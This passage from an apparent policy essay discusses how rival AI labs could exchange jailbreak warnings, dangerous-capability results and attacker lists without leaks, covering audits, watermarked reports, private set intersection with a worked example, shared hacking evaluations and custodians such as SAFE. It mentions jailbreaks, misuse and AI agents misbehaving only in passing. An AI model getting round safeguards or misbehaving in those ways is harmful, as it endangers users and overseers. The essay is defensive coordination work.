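
Dated research plans would help an auditor distinguish independent discovery from a leak. Each quarter, A could rank its planned projects and compute a hash of the document, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A would give an outsider the hash and keep the plan secret. If B later complained, A could show the plan to an auditor, who would check it against the hash. Suppose the plan lists two-thirds of the similar projects that A would have started anyway. In the earlier example, the chance of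 a leak would then rise to 31% for a similar project that isn't in the plan. The auditor would have fewer cases to investigate, although a project's absence from the plan wouldn't prove a leak.

A could defeat this check by listing every idea its researchers have had, so the plan would need budgets as well as rankings. Quarterly plans may also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's agents took about four days to prove and check their Navier–Stokes result.

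B could also mark each reader's copy of a report by varying some harmless wording. Six either-or choices produce 64 versions, enough to give each of 40 readers a different one. If a passage containing enough of these choices turned up in a product plan, B would know whose copy it came from, but it couldn't trace a summary in someone's own words this way.

Marks may be more useful for finding out whether a lab has trained a model on a rival's report. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) develops methods that help auditors assess, after training, which data a model learned from. In a simple version of this test, B would put a random string of characters in its report. An auditor would then check whether A's model gave that string a higher probability than any of 999 similar strings that weren't in its training data. If B's string wasn't in the training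 data either, the chance of it ranking first would be one in 1,000. The auditor would need access to the model, and a negative result wouldn't clear A, because a model can learn a report's content without memorising the string.

An outside auditor could combine all these records and interview staff. Suppose the auditor examines 10 of the 40 items and recognises one in five of the leaks among them. The chance of finding any given leak is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, the figure in the first calculation. To reach 20%, the auditor would have to examine every item.

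There is no settled way to do such audits. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field should work on. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations.

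The labs that signed the White House accord must hire external auditors by the end of December, and they could ask those auditors to also check how they handle rivals' information. A good report would help a lab show that it had "reasonable internal controls", as the U.S. Senate bill requires. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could accredit the auditors. But The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set it up without government oversight, so the labs would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

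A whistleblower can report a conversation that no log recorded. The most likely whistleblower is someone on the safety team who sees B's finding reappear in A's plans, since product researchers wouldn't recognise it. That person needs a contact outside the lab and should be able to report the leak by item number and date, without repeating the secret.

Limits on reassignment are the easiest rules to check, because an auditor only has to compare the list of readers with staff records. The auditor could tell whether A moved Mei to capability research before her waiting period ended, but not whether she informally advised her old colleagues.

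So these checks are much better at catching carelessness than at catching two people who deliberately pass on a secret in a private conversation. A source lab can reduce the risk of deliberate leaks by sending less information that a competitor would want.

### Sending less, later, or as a test

B can leave its name, its model's score and its release plans out of a warning. A warning about a jailbreak is almost as useful without these details, but for a capability result they may be what A needs. If A's head of security reads only that "a model may soon be able to break into well-defended networks", they will know to hurry but not which defences to repair first. A also has to trust B's judgement about what to cut, since it can't see what is missing.

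Delaying the whole warning would leave A exposed to the attack, so B could send details of the attack immediately and hold back its own test scores until it publishes them. But B has a commercial reason to call everything sensitive, and A would have to trust it not to.

B could also send A a test instead of the result. Suppose B's unreleased model can break into networks, and B gives A the 50 tasks it used to discover this. If A's model completes 30 of them, A knows it has a problem without learning how B's model did. The Frontier Model Forum has already built some datasets this way and plans to share more tools that are too sensitive to publish.

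If A's model completes none of the tasks, however, A may conclude there is nothing to worry about, even though attackers could soon be using a model like B's. The test itself is also a hint, because B probably had a reason to write it. B could weaken the hint by sending tests on a fixed schedule, regardless of how its models score. Felstead suggests that labs develop standard evaluations together, in which case a test would reveal less about any one lab. B would still have to trust A not to train its models on the tasks, and such training could also make the models better at hacking.

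### Matching attackers without exchanging lists

Attackers often use more than one company's AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Two labs would therefore like to know which suspicious accounts or network addresses they have both seen. If they exchanged full lists, each would also learn about the other's customers, including innocent ones.

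Hashing every address before exchanging the lists wouldn't protect them. The most common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so B could hash them all and look for A's. Private set intersection (PSI) prevents this by adding secret keys. It finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a version with these steps:

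1. The labs agree on a hash function, and each uses it to turn its entries into numbers.
2. Each lab encrypts its numbers with its own secret key and sends them to the other.
3. B encrypts A's numbers a second time, with B's key, and returns them. A does the same to the numbers it received from B.
4. A compares the two sets of double-encrypted numbers. Any number in both sets comes from an entry on both lists.

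This works because the order of encryption doesn't matter. One way to encrypt a number *x* is to raise it to a secret power and keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime. If A's power is *a* and B's is *b*, then (*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*.

Here is an example with unrealistically small numbers. The prime is 23, A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. Each lab has two suspicious accounts, one of which is the same:

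| Account | Hash | After one key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's list only | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| On both lists, sent by A | 7 | 21 | **14** |
| On both lists, sent by B | 7 | 17 | **14** |
| On B's list only | 11 | 5 | 10 |

A sees that 14 appears twice and knows which of its own entries produced it. It also receives B's 5 and turns it into 10, but without B's key it can't work out the account. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the key by trying every possibility. Google's *Private Join and Compute*, a tool based on the same idea, hides the underlying values as long as one of the two keys stays secret. Google has used PSI with Mastercard to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases, according to *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022).

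PSI doesn't stop a lab from lying about its list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) points out that a dishonest participant could learn the other side's whole list by entering every possible value. B could refuse suspiciously long lists, but it wouldn't notice if A added the addresses of 50 companies to find out which ones B had flagged. An auditor would have to check that A's entries came from A's own records.

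A method for larger groups reveals only entries that appear on at least a set number of participants' lists. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested it on network records from Canadian research and educational institutions. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, it took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have taken days. Six AI labs could run it every hour. In the simpler version, they would have to trust whoever combines the data not to collude with a participant.

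PSI finds only exact matches, so it wouldn't match two slightly different wordings of the same attack. *BinaryShield* (2025) turns a suspicious prompt into a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that is similar for similar prompts. It then randomly flips some of the digits to protect the user's privacy. If two labs each flipped 10% of the digits at random, their fingerprints of the same prompt would agree on about 82% of the digits, compared with about 50% for unrelated prompts. The labs wouldn't need a trusted intermediary, but they would sometimes miss a match or suspect an innocent user.

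The main drawback of matching for safety is that it gives no early warning. If B has caught an attacker who hasn't reached A yet, the attacker isn't on A's list, so A learns nothing. Matching also doesn't protect capability results. The Forum's published accounts of its exchange don't mention PSI, so it is unclear whether any members use it for this.

### Who could hold the secrets?

A neutral custodian could receive B's full report, remove anything that identifies B, and send each lab only what it needs. It could also run B's hacking tasks on A's unreleased model and tell A only whether the model was dangerous. Neither lab would see the other's secrets. But the custodian would need staff skilled enough to understand the reports, and each step would take time.

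The Forum is the obvious candidate, since its legal and technical systems already handle the exchange. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Meserole runs the Forum, but the point is reasonable, because trust takes time to build. The Forum's members fund it, though, so it might be reluctant to accuse one of them of a leak. Its staff would also need limits on their next jobs, as Mei does.

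The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would spread control more widely. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings, and that SAFE could publish reusable tests. The draft states that "trust is not a security control". Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

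But SAFE is mainly for incidents in which AI agents misbehave or cause a security breach, so it wouldn't replace the Forum's exchange of unpublished capability results. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't belong to the alliance behind SAFE.

A government institute doesn't compete with the labs, and it can combine their reports with classified intelligence. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry for finding and repairing software flaws (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The administration has since opened one in the Treasury Department, called Gold Eagle, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software, which are less sensitive for AI labs to share with each other than their models' test results.

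Government channels can also be slow. The White House ordered a separate AI information-sharing centre in 2025, but Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that a senior cybersecurity official still knew of no completion date in February 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government-run clearinghouses "simply fail to deliver timely, actionable value". That criticism is based on older programmes, and Gold Eagle might do better.

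Labs may worry more about what a government would do with a warning. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government. After that episode, a lab might hesitate to report its own jailbreaks to a federal agency. Hersman concludes that companies and government need a permanent centre for combining information about AI threats, so they don't have to improvise in a crisis. To get candid reports, such a centre would probably need its own wall between the people who receive warnings and those who can order a model offline.

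Software could do some of a custodian's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across customers' conversations while limiting OpenAI staff's access to them. A lab could build something similar to run a rival's jailbreaks against its models and show engineers only the ones that worked. The rival would still have to trust the lab that built the system, or an auditor who had inspected it.

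### Publishing to everyone

If B publishes a warning, A has nothing to keep secret. A gets no head start over other labs, and developers outside the Forum get the warning too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a public warning of this kind, covering attempts to misuse Claude. But it came out in September and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted as far back as December 2025, so anyone who relied on the report could have waited nine months for some of the information. Anthropic also shared intelligence privately with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

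Publishing works best for jailbreaks that labs have already fixed and for attackers' general methods, because attackers can read public reports too. It is a poor way to warn rivals about a jailbreak that still works, and B could never safely publish some details about biological weapons. Publishing a capability result could also lead competitors to speed up, as in Ding's model. Readers would still have to trust B's account, even though a warning that a new model is dangerously capable also promotes the model.
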